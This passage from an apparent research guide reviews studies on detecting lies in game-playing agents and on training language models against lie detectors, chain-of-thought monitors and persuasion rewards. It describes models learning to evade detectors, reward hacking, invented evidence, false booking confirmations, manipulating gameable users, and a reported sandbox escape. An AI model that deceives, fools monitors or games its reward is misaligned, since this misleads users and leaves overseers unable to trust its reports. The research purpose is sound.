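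If Italy's position is worth 0.20 under its own plan, 0.30 if both sides honour the deal and 0.10 if Austria betrays it, the bait is 0.10 and the switch is 0.20. A small network uses the three differences and the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie. Players marked their own messages as truthful or not, so the training labels fit the definition of a lie well.

In a test on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. The one false alarm was an offer to Russia from Germany, which could have gained from a betrayal but kept its word. This illustrates that the three differences measure the opportunity to deceive, not the decision to do it. CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which had no explicit proposal to evaluate. A language model asked to judge the messages directly caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 412 truthful messages.

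Wongkamjan and colleagues want the detector to prompt human players to think again before accepting a suspicious offer. They didn't train any agent on its output, so their results don't show what an agent would learn if its reward depended on the detector.

### The price of a wrong accusation

When lies are rare, even a good listener makes many false accusations. About 5% of the messages in the Diplomacy data were lies. Suppose a listener catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truthful messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 40 of the 50 lies and 95 of the 950 truthful messages. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, would be right.

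If a correct accusation earns 1 and a wrong one costs c, an accusation with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)c. It is worth making when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Accusing the sender of every flagged message would earn 40 − 95 = −55, so the listener learns never to accuse, even though its flags carry useful information. At c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, and the same accusations earn about +16. They break even at c = 40/95, or about 0.42. If the penalty for a wrong accusation is close to zero, the listener does best by accusing everyone.

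The right penalty also changes during training. If speakers become more honest and only 1% of messages are lies, the same listener flags 8 lies and 99 truthful messages, so about 7% of its flags are right. With a penalty of 0.25, accusing now lowers the listener's average reward, so it stops accusing, which may make lying worthwhile again.

The experiments of Saad and colleagues show what happens when accusations are too cheap. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play an investigator in a simplified version of Avalon, with two hidden evil players among the four others. After each round, the model named its suspects. Training began with imitation and continued with GRPO, where one of the rewards was the F1 score:

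$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{evil players named}}{\text{players named} + 2}$$

An investigator with no information expects half the players it names to be evil. Its expected score is then 0.33 for naming one player, 0.50 for two, 0.60 for three and 0.67 for all four, so it does best by accusing everyone. Another reward gave credit for rating evil players as highly suspicious but deducted nothing for rating good players the same way.

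With these rewards, the model named 2.97 players per round on average, and 62% of its accusations were correct. It identified exactly the two evil players at the end of 33% of games, slightly fewer than after imitation alone. Saad and colleagues then replaced two of the five rewards. One new reward was for classifying each player correctly as good or evil, and the other was for suspecting evil players more than good ones. Suspecting everybody equally now earned only half of each. With the new rewards, the model named 1.95 players per round, 80% of its accusations were correct, and it identified the exact pair in 64% of games.

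Language models wrote the dialogue in these games. In 20 games between people, the model trained with the revised rewards gave an exact answer 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the one trained with the original rewards, but the untrained model also reached 40%. The reward is also based on players' roles instead of their lies, so the model is rewarded for naming an evil player who has said nothing false, but not for catching a good player who invents a sighting.

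### Scoring probabilities instead of accusations

A designer can avoid setting a price for wrong accusations by asking the listener for a probability. If the listener says that a message is a lie with probability q, the *logarithmic score* is ln q if it was a lie and ln(1 − q) if it wasn't. When the true probability is p, the expected reward is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The best answer is therefore the listener's actual estimate. If a flagged message has a 30% chance of being a lie, the expected score is −0.61 for answering 0.30, −0.93 for answering 0.05 and −2.11 for answering 0.95.

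This rewards the listener for evidence that is too weak to justify an accusation. If the listener ignored its flags and always answered 5%, it would average −0.20 per message. Answering 30% for flagged messages and about 1% for the rest improves the average to −0.14. With accusations at c = 1, the same flags did not help the listener. The score also doesn't need retuning when speakers become more or less honest, because the best answer is still the true probability. The listening loss in the Among Us experiments works the same way, but it scores the probability the listener gives to the true impostor instead of the probability of a lie.

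The score has no lower limit, so a listener that gives a lie a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty. Restricting probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 limits the worst score to about −4.6. The designer still has to decide how high a probability justifies voting a player out or interrupting a negotiation, but can set and change that threshold after training.

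## Putting a lie detector into the reward

A lie detector can also set the speaker's reward. If Red loses points whenever the detector flags a message, inventing a sighting of Purple should no longer benefit Red. But Red can avoid the penalty either by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a language model trained with a lie detector learns to be honest or to evade the detector. The result depended on how many lies the detector caught, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty.

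### Preference labels from a detector

The experiment simulates a company that pays people to compare a model's answers. Low-cost labellers often prefer a lie to the truth because they don't notice the lie. High-cost labellers, such as experts, notice lies but are too expensive to check every answer. The company therefore has experts label a small sample, trains a detector on it, and then sends experts only the answers the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave call this procedure SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors.

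The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

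The detector reads the model's internal activations at the end of an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for the final test and used the remaining 58,500 to train the model. Lowering the score at which the detector flags an answer makes it stricter. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

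A formula stood in for the labellers. An undetected lie scores 2, a truthful answer scores 1 and a detected lie scores −1. The chance that the labellers prefer the lie to the truth is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where R is the score. This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the detected lie, and the figure is still there in the second version of the paper, but it doesn't follow from their scores. A follow-up paper from 2026 with the same scores gives 12%.

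Most experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave first trained it to imitate the preferred answers, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty, and then trained it with either DPO or GRPO. DPO trained the model directly on the labelled pairs, while GRPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The detector affected training only through the labels. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

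### When the model became honest

With GRPO, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies, and was mostly honest when the detector caught more. The change was abrupt, but the threshold is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives it as about 60% for the same kind of reward model.

With DPO, the model lied in fewer than 25% of its answers at realistic detection rates, and lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. The table shows three trained models that Cundy and Gleave examined closely on 100 prompts each. The third column, calculated from the scores, gives the share of training pairs in which the labellers would prefer the lie.

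| Algorithm | Lies caught by the detector | Pairs with the lie preferred | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

For comparison, the original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers. In the last row, the labellers preferred the truthful answer in most pairs, yet the model learned to lie almost all the time.

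Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. With GRPO, the model tries new answers during training, and if a lie scores well, it learns to produce more like it. With DPO, the model trains on one fixed pair of answers per question. When the detector is weak, labellers prefer lies more often, and the model can learn that preference, but it has little opportunity to learn which lies score well.

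The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, GRPO models with a penalty strength below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, and lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty had little effect on DPO models.

The KL penalty barely discouraged the invented sightings in the Among Us experiments, but lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also had to get past a detector. Its answers became more repetitive and formulaic as the penalty weakened. The penalty probably discouraged evasion because getting past the detector required unusual text. The mostly honest reference model also helped, because a penalty for moving away from a dishonest one would discourage honesty.

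Nearly all answers from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's training threshold. Many of its lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught some of them, but with more false alarms.

### When a lie pays

If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie's average score is

$$(1-p)\times 2 + p\times(-1) = 2 - 3p$$

The truth always scores 1, so lying pays only if 2 − 3p is greater than 1, which means that p is below 1/3. (The labels give a slightly higher limit. If a reward model can't tell detected lies from undetected ones, it will favour lying when labellers prefer the lie in more than half the pairs, which happens when p is below about 0.38.)

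The detector used to train the model in the last row of the table caught 57% of lies, well above either limit. A model that chose its lies at random would have received an average reward of 0.29 per lie, less than a third of what it could get by telling the truth. Lying still brought more reward than telling the truth because p is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model can choose which lies to tell.

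Suppose lies come in ten equally common kinds, and the detector always catches seven of them and never catches the other three. Lies chosen at random are then caught 70% of the time and score −0.1 on average, but a model that tells only the three undetected kinds scores 2 every time. If the detector catches nine kinds, the tenth still scores 2. A heavier penalty doesn't help either. With −10 for a detected lie, random lying scores better than honesty only when the detection rate p is below 1/12, but a kind of lie that the detector never catches still scores 2.

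So under these scores, the best policy is to lie undetected whenever the detector has a reliable blind spot. Better detection can still lead training to produce an honest model, because it leaves fewer missed lies from which the reward model can learn where the blind spots are. With 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector that catches 70% misses 17,550, one that catches 90% misses 5,850, and one that catches 99% misses 585.

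Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second kind of reward model, trained directly on the scores to estimate how likely an answer is to get each one. This reward model identified about 55% of the lies the detector missed when the detector caught 70% of all lies, about 35% when it caught 88%, and almost none when it caught nearly 100%. The reward model also learned more efficiently from the data, so GRPO models trained with it needed a better detector before they became honest.

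Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the model's lying rose from about 25% with the 88% detector to about 90% with the 70% one, a much sharper rise than in the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies. The break-even point may account for part of the jump. This reward model outputs an expected score, so a lie that it gives a probability u of going undetected earns 3u − 1, which exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only if u is above 2/3. GRPO therefore discourages a lie with u = 0.60, which earns 0.8, and reinforces one with u = 0.70, which earns 1.1, so a small change in the reward model's estimates can cause a large change in behaviour.

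The same arithmetic shows why a company would want a detector despite this risk. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Experts label 3,000 answers to find 300 lies, and a detector trained on these labels catches 80% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The experts then review the 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful answers it flags, which brings their total to 18,000 labels. If they had instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would have caught 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would have been 1.55, more than for a truthful answer. (Cundy and Gleave give 1.475 for this case, but their formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4, as long as the model doesn't learn to evade it.

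### Larger models and less suitable detectors

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent replication. This time the team used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

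The main measure was the share of all answers that were deceptive and that a fixed detector missed. When the detector used for labelling caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear when the labelling detector caught at least 80% of lies, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which had only one training run. It was weaker at lower detection rates and noisier for Qwen.

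This result wasn't obvious in advance. A detector can separate lies from truth more accurately using a larger model's activations, but a larger reward model can also learn more about what the detector misses. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger reference models were more honest to begin with, which compensated for this. Even so, training with a detector that missed only one lie in a hundred left a rate of 14%, or about one answer in seven.

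The detector worked much less well when its training data differed from the answers it was tested on. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained and tested on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers with Llama and 1.9% with Qwen. One trained on a different set of lies wrongly flagged 3.7% with Llama and between 43% and 67% with Qwen. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models was tested on answers generated by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At high detection rates, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

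A conversational agent is likely to cause such a mismatch, because its messages change as it learns. A detector trained on crewmates' messages from the first week may perform poorly on their messages from the fourth.

False alarms matter even more if the designer skips the expert review and penalises every flagged answer. In this version, called SOLiD-Defer, a flagged truthful answer scores −1, just like a detected lie. It is closest to what a designer would do in the five-player game, where no expert is available to check each of Red's messages. In preliminary tests, Cundy and Gleave found that lying increased again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies and false alarms became common. They suggest that the false alarms helped the reward model learn what triggers the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this increase. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both versions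 led to undetected lies in roughly 10 to 20% of answers when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. In a separate test, penalising flagged answers did no worse than expert review, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of truthful answers.

All of these experiments used single answers that a reader could check against the background facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads only the text can easily spot such lies and would do better than one that reads activations. A designer whose game keeps a full record of where everyone was should check Red's sightings against that record first. Detectors that read activations are more useful when only the speaker has the relevant information, and neither paper tested that case.

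### Whether to train on a monitor

Many researchers think developers should never use a monitor's output in training. Undetected lies still earn the highest reward, which supports their view. Training can also ruin the monitor for its other uses. Suppose a detector catches 57% of lies with almost no false alarms, and the model lies in 22% of its answers. About 11% of the unflagged answers are then lies. After training like that in the last row of the table, more than 90% of the unflagged answers are lies, but a developer who still trusted the detector would think the model had become more honest.

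One argument for including a detector is that labellers already reward lies they don't notice. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers prefer the lie 73% of the time without a detector, so leaving it out still favours lying. They also expect companies to adopt similar methods to save money, perhaps without thinking of it as training on a monitor. Alerting labellers when an answer looks deceptive has the same effect as training on a monitor directly.

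Cundy and Gleave agree that optimising against a monitor generally seems unwise, but conclude that it can work under certain conditions. They make four recommendations:

- Use a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the kind of text that matters.
- Use an algorithm that learns from existing answers, such as DPO, in preference to one that explores.
- Keep a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest reference model.
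- Keep another monitor out of training, and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

The first recommendation is hard to verify, because a detector's score on a fixed set of lies doesn't show how it will perform against a model that is learning to evade it. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluated detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, but didn't train any of the models against them, which it lists as a limitation.

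GRPO and PPO, the usual choices for conversational agents that learn by playing one another, both explore. A designer following the second recommendation could instead train with DPO on pairs of messages from finished games, using both the detector and the listeners' responses to decide which message is better. Repeating this with new messages after each round would bring back some exploration, and with it some of the risk.

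Where the detector enters the process also matters. In SOLiD it affects only the labels, so the model never gets a reward for its activations. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, models can learn to hide deception when a detector's output goes directly into the reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) confirms this in a coding task, though a strong enough KL penalty can prevent it.

The fourth recommendation is the easiest to adopt and doesn't depend on who is right about the other three. In the five-player game, a designer could train with the lie detector and use the record of players' movements only for testing. If the detector flags lies less often but reported sightings contradict the record at least as often as before, Red has learned to evade the detector.

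### What OpenAI does

Developers face the same choice with a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This text can reveal that a model plans to cheat or deceive. If an automated grader lowers the reward whenever it detects such a plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

OpenAI's policy is to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) it disclosed that it had failed to do so in some training runs. The graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores that affected the reward, according to a review of the disclosure by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI found little sign of harm in these cases, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure would make the chain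 of thought less useful for monitoring, and says it still aims to avoid grading it.

The chain of thought can become less informative in other ways. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI calls this an open research priority. Reports that OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning less visible to improve the model's capabilities remain unconfirmed.

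OpenAI does use detectors that read activations, but as alarms. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, they are the first layer of a system that monitors all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and the system alerts people if they may need to step in. OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

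A lie detector used as an alarm stays useful as long as the model doesn't learn to evade it. Keeping the detector out of the reward removes the most direct way for the model to learn this, but there is still a weaker one. If developers keep changing the training until the alarms stop, they may select a model that doesn't trigger the detector, whether or not the model is honest.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both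 during training and again before deployment. A designer who puts a lie detector into the reward also needs to test it repeatedly, because a detector that works at the start of training may fail by the end.

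## How agents exploit rewards for persuasion

A model that learns which lies a detector misses can earn reward without meeting the designer's goal. Models can exploit rewards for beliefs, votes and judges' ratings too. Each of these rewards is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a goal the designer can't observe directly or often enough. The damage depends on how strongly training optimizes the proxy and on where the proxy and the goal differ.

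### When a proxy can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of proxy exploitation, which they call reward hacking. Let J(π) be the return that policy π can expect from the true reward, and J̃(π) the return it can expect from the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

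$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

Suppose crewmates who report only what they saw win 60% of their games and raise the summed belief in the true impostor by 0.8, while those who accuse loudly win 50% and raise it by 1.1. A reward for raising this belief is then hackable, because training crewmates to accuse loudly instead of reporting what they saw increases the reward but lowers their win rate.

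Hackable proxies are hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If its reward covers only the attic, it earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the attic is worth half as much. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can happen while the robot follows a fixed plan, but one can if it acts randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time does an average of 1.5 rooms' worth of work for an average reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans only the attic does less work and earns 1.

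Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can act at random, as language models do, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove this limit.

Potential-based shaping with the closing deduction meets this standard only relative to the outcome reward. If the designer also wants crewmates to be honest, the reward for winning is itself a proxy that agents can exploit.

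The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards can be hackable because of a policy that training would never find, so hackability doesn't mean that exploitation will happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version of this definition in which such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. A designer can apply this idea by checking whether the agent serves the goal worse after training than before.

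### Too much training on a proxy

Agents often start exploiting a proxy reward late in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this begins. They needed a true reward they could query constantly, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used PPO to train language models to maximize the smaller models' scores, and tracked the scores from both the large and small reward models.

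The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20. It is back where it started at a divergence of about 148. A designer who records only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

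Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true score. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can keep training near the peak true score, but finding that peak still requires a measure of the true goal.

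*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and found the same curve when it used GPT-4's preferences as the true score. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as the closest precedent for its own work.

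### Four places where persuasion can go wrong

A persuasive message earns a score, which should reflect a listener's belief. That belief should lead to a decision that serves the designer's goal.

| Link | How it breaks | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Message to score | Wording raises the number without a better argument | Strange text, or appeals aimed at the measurement |
| Score to belief | The agent learns what moves one listener or judge | High scores in training, little effect on other listeners |
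| Belief to decision | Listeners agree but don't act, or change their minds later | Rising belief, flat votes or sales |
| Decision to goal | Listeners do what the reward favours, for bad reasons or at their own cost | More success, but less accuracy or more harm |

### From message to score

The crudest way agents exploit a persuasion reward is by producing gibberish, as happened in Among Us under a weak KL penalty. A stronger penalty prevents this, but it does much less to stop agents from manipulating the measured reward with ordinary sentences.

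In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three messages. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

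The trained prosecutors used more of what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, such as "I urge you to update your belief". Since the juror reports its belief as a number, a sentence like this may change the report more than it changes the juror's view of the case. A designer can test for this by deleting such sentences and asking the juror again.

### From score to belief

When GPT-4o supplied the training labels for social role plays, part of the improvement hardly showed up in human ratings. In other cases, scores do carry over to people.

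In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. In one method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This method selects among replies without updating the persuading model, so it is not reinforcement learning.

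Selecting among candidate replies increased the persuasive effect of open Llama models by 2.32 percentage points. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points, possibly because their replies were more alike.

Training on simulated listeners can also make a model more persuasive to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. People who compared pitches from the trained and untrained models chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

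Training with several different listeners should make the quirks of any one listener less useful, but this can fail if the speaker can tell the listeners apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice.

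Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. The users' background descriptions contained hints about who was gameable, but the effect remained when Williams and colleagues left them out. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A designer who varies the listeners therefore has to check the results for each kind, because an average can hide the harm.

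### From belief to decision

Listeners can become receptive without ever committing, as they did when Liu and colleagues gave belief too much weight. They can also change their minds after the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on people's opinions remained a month later. A reward based on the listener's belief straight after a message would have counted the whole effect, including the larger part that faded.

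One possible remedy is to cap the belief reward, but the cap has to limit the reward's share of the advantage that updates the model. Limiting only the points it can earn to less than the value of the decision is not enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, belief rewards were already worth less than full acceptance, and they still did harm at the highest weight.

### From decision to goal: studies of people

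A listener can make the decision that the reward favours and still be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and ten judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

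| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

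Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

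The reward is a more likely explanation than inattention for why the trained models' wrong outputs misled evaluators. Evaluators spent as much time on these models' outputs as on the untrained models', or slightly more. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

Accuracy fell less in political persuasion. Selecting the reply with the highest predicted effect lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points with the Llama models, about as many points as it added to persuasion. Changing the instructions affected accuracy more. A GPT-4o version from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using a language model with web search,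 whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

People's beliefs can also change a lot without becoming more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions they had been unsure about with an assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer. After conversations averaging just over a minute, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but 47% of their answers were correct, compared with 50% before. An agent rewarded for making listeners more certain would have earned a high reward for these conversations.

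### From decision to goal: simulated listeners

The increase in false claims was far larger in the simulated trials. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of convicting, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also invented more claims when they later sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

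The smaller prosecutor gave false information more often when it trained with a sceptical juror. It did so in 73% of trials after training with a juror who began undecided, and in nearly all trials after training with the sceptical one. Adding a stubborn listener to improve a speaker's arguments can therefore make the speaker lie more.

Many of these inventions may not have been deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor model whether invented claims were true according to the evidence. Any given version of the model found it easier to recognise claims from later in training as false. But later versions were worse at recognising the same claims, and all versions made more mistakes when questioned in the middle of a trial. Training seems to have made the inventions more blatant and the model less able to notice them. The same model played the juror and counted the false claims,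 which is a weakness of the study.

Williams and colleagues found a clearer incentive to deceive in a booking task. The user asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the chatbot low ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

El and Zou trained Llama and Qwen models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, though it was often rare initially. Disinformation rose by 188.6% in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One version of Qwen misrepresented products in about 15 sales pitches, up from 9, and gained almost no sales.

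The 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report together in their abstract come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The evidence for some increase in deceptive marketing is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that the increase is proportional to the gain in sales.

### Penalties for false claims

The KL penalty does little to prevent false booking confirmations or invented witnesses, as with the invented sightings in Among Us. Penalizing these fabrications directly requires something to check each message against, such as the fixed list of evidence that comes with each Old Bailey trial.

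Wei and colleagues compared several remedies and found that combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few clean examples to imitate, and a penalty for unacceptable strategies gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. The resulting models balanced the two about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training the prosecutor to detect invented claims didn't reliably make it more honest, which suggests that the penalty should depend on whether a claim matches the evidence, not on whether the speaker recognises it as false.

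A detector that reads the model's activations may have trouble for a similar reason. Wen and colleagues tried one that was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model whose developers had deliberately trained it to write such code. On programs from their own trained model, it was little better than guessing.

Penalties can also lead a model to switch to another form of manipulation. In the booking task, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A lie detector wouldn't flag that question because it isn't a lie, and the user still doesn't learn about the error.

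Mixing general safety examples into the training data worked even less well. In the therapy task, it reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could convince a developer that the problem was solved.

A cap on the belief reward would reduce the incentive to lie when honest evidence is strong. Suppose an honest report raises the summed belief by 0.5 and an invented sighting raises it by 0.9. With a cap of 0.3, both earn 0.3. But a crewmate who saw nothing might raise the sum by only 0.05 with an honest report, so an invented sighting would still earn 0.25 more. These persuasion experiments didn't compare capped and uncapped rewards, so the benefit is untested.

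### Persuasion with accurate evidence

Persuading someone with accurate, relevant evidence is legitimate, and an agent that learns to do this better is working as intended. In the Old Bailey trials, both logical arguments and invented claims were associated with larger changes in belief, and the reward allowed the prosecutor to use either.

The political experiments suggest that false claims may not help persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The estimated effect was −0.73 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Across all the experiments, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage. The GPT-4o version whose accuracy fell to 62% made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from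 fewer than 10, so it also made more true claims. Errors may have been a side effect of making so many claims, in which case checking them before sending would reduce persuasion only slightly.

Imitation was safer than selection in the same experiments. Llama models trained on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made accurate claims 4.89 percentage points more often, with no clear change in persuasiveness.

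Some models trained for success showed no measured loss of honesty. El and Zou's Llama model became more popular with simulated social media users while its disinformation fell from 7.78% of posts to between 5.5% and 6.6%, depending on the training method. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose employers would profit from denying customers a refund or another benefit. Before each simulated conversation, the agent had to show it knew what the customer was owed, so an honest mistake wouldn't count as a lie. Training on rewards that favoured the business didn't raise the rate of lying beyond chance variation, and training for honesty lowered it.

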